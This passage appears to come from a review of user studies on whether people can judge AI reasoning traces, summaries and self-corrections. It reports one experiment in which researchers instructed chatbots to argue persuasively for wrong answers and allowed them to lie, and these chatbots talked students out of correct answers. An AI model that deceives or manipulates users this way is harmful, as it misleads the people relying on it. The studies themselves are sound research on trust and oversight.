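The format that starts with a plan was the most popular, but people located far fewer errors in it than in plain step-by-step reasoning. People most often chose the series of smaller questions as the format that made errors easiest to locate. They located most of the errors in it, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

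The difference in false-alarm rates may come down to three people, since the rates fit roughly 2 people out of 26 for plain reasoning and 5 out of 24 for the smaller questions. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, one after another. Someone who had just read a correct version could spot a planted error by comparing the two, which a user with a single trace can't do. The gap in locating errors is larger and harder to dismiss.

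Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Their choices agreed only weakly, scoring between 0.11 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When readers disagree about which step was decisive, most of them can't be right. The study didn't measure which steps influenced the model, so we can't tell from it how far off the participants were.

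That matters for self-correction because it is hard to tell from the text how much a step influences the answer. In the earlier example about binary digits, the sentence that led to the correct answer only introduced a conversion to decimal, while in the octagon example a conspicuous "Wait" introduced a check that had no effect. If readers can't agree on the key step in a clear solution of about four steps, they will probably struggle to tell which corrections affect the answer in a trace of several thousand words.

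### Reading the reasoning through the answer

People may also judge the reasoning by whether they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, 800 people each saw one picture of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Trust tended to be higher when people agreed with the verdict (a correlation of 0.82).

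An appendix splits the results by whether the verdict matched the judgment of the people who had labeled the situations. This is how often participants reported an error in the reasoning:

| | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |

When the verdict was "wrong", people caught more flaws but also reported far more errors in reasoning that had none. For contradictions, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.9 with a matching verdict and 1.5 with an opposing one. An unwelcome verdict seems to have made people more suspicious but no better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. The 4% comes from a handful of people, so the apparent fall in sensitivity may not be real, but there is no sign of a rise.

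The verdict also affected trust more than the reasoning did. Participants gave an average trust rating of 3.10 out of 7 when the model agreed with their verdict but its reasoning was contradictory, and 1.97 when it disagreed but its reasoning was sound. Moral questions may exaggerate this effect, because most people have an opinion before they read the model's argument. Someone facing an unfamiliar integral has no such opinion and has more reason to look at the working.

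People also reported errors less often when the reasoning contained phrases like "without doubt" (40.5% of cases, compared with 47% for neutral phrasing), but their trust stayed the same. These averages include both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

Contradictions were among the easiest flaws to notice, and missing steps were the hardest. Across all verdicts, people reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction but only 39% of those with a missing step. Kim and colleagues' study of people answering general-knowledge questions suggests that noticing a contradiction can be useful. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

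A self-correction is an inconsistency that is marked in the reasoning itself. In the jacket trace, $50 and $48 can't both be right, and an attentive reader would notice this even without the word "wait". Marking the inconsistency could make it a clearer warning of a possible error, or it could reassure the reader that the model has fixed the problem. A summary that gives only $48 removes the warning.

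### Learning from an assistant's record

Even if people can't judge individual answers, they might learn from experience which assistant to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. Students first answered 30 two-option questions and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, a "helpful" chatbot always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the chatbot always disagreed with the student.

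In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the helpful chatbot changed students' minds 95% of the time and the unhelpful one 61%. In the second experiment, students weren't told the correct answers, and the rates were nearly equal (90% for the helpful chatbot and 89% for the unhelpful one), even though the unhelpful chatbot had given four wrong answers in a row.

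The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The last question was now one that the student had answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and every chatbot argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many gave up their right answer:

| | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
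|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students learned which chatbot to trust when they were given feedback. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded slightly more people than the one that had always been right, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

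People can learn to trust an assistant without learning which of its answers to trust. A good record is normally a sound reason to believe an assistant, but the students who had seen the helpful chatbot get everything right were the easiest to mislead when it argued for something false.

Conversations changed more minds than hints did (42% versus 17% overall). Since the last answer was always wrong in this experiment, all of that extra persuasion was harmful. But students showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones on the first question, where they had felt confident and the chatbot had no track record yet. When they disagreed with the chatbot, it changed their minds 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On the last question in the first two experiments, where students felt unsure, the chatbot was no more persuasive when it was right. People seem to need some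 knowledge of their own to recognize a bad argument.

Jones and colleagues told their chatbots to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake. An ordinary assistant's record is also much harder to judge. The students needed feedback even to distinguish a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong.

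Learning what a model's self-corrections indicate would be much harder. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 67% of answers with a correction were right, compared with 83% of those without. To detect a difference of that size reliably, a user would have to check the model's answers to roughly 400 questions and remember which ones included a correction. Few people will do this, and those who do would have to start again when the developer replaces the model or changes how it writes its summaries.

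### From whole traces to the corrections inside them

None of these studies isolates self-correction, and some left little or no room for it. The sound reasoning in *Critical or Compliant?* came from a model instructed not to contradict its earlier statements, so it could hardly have corrected itself. Lim and colleagues used short, orderly solutions. Their results show how people read polished arguments, so they are more useful for thinking about summaries than about traces full of false starts.

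Palod and colleagues showed people raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, at least one of which contained "But wait" passages that its summary left out. People were somewhat better at judging answers with traces than with summaries, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from the corrections, because the traces were also much longer than the summaries and included calculations that readers could follow.

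The readers may not have treated backtracking as a warning. Hassid and colleagues found that R1 backtracked more in traces that led to wrong answers, so if backtracking had made the readers suspicious, they should have accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no reasoning. They accepted about as many. But the backtracking may have put readers off while the amount of work shown won them over, which could produce the same totals.

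Palod and colleagues' existing data could help separate these explanations. Researchers could count the changes of course in each trace and check whether readers accepted answers less often when there were more. They would have to compare traces of similar length on similarly hard problems, and with only 25 readers they would probably need more data. If readers accepted answers equally often after hesitant and fluent traces, both when the answers were right and when they were wrong, that would suggest they were ignoring the corrections.
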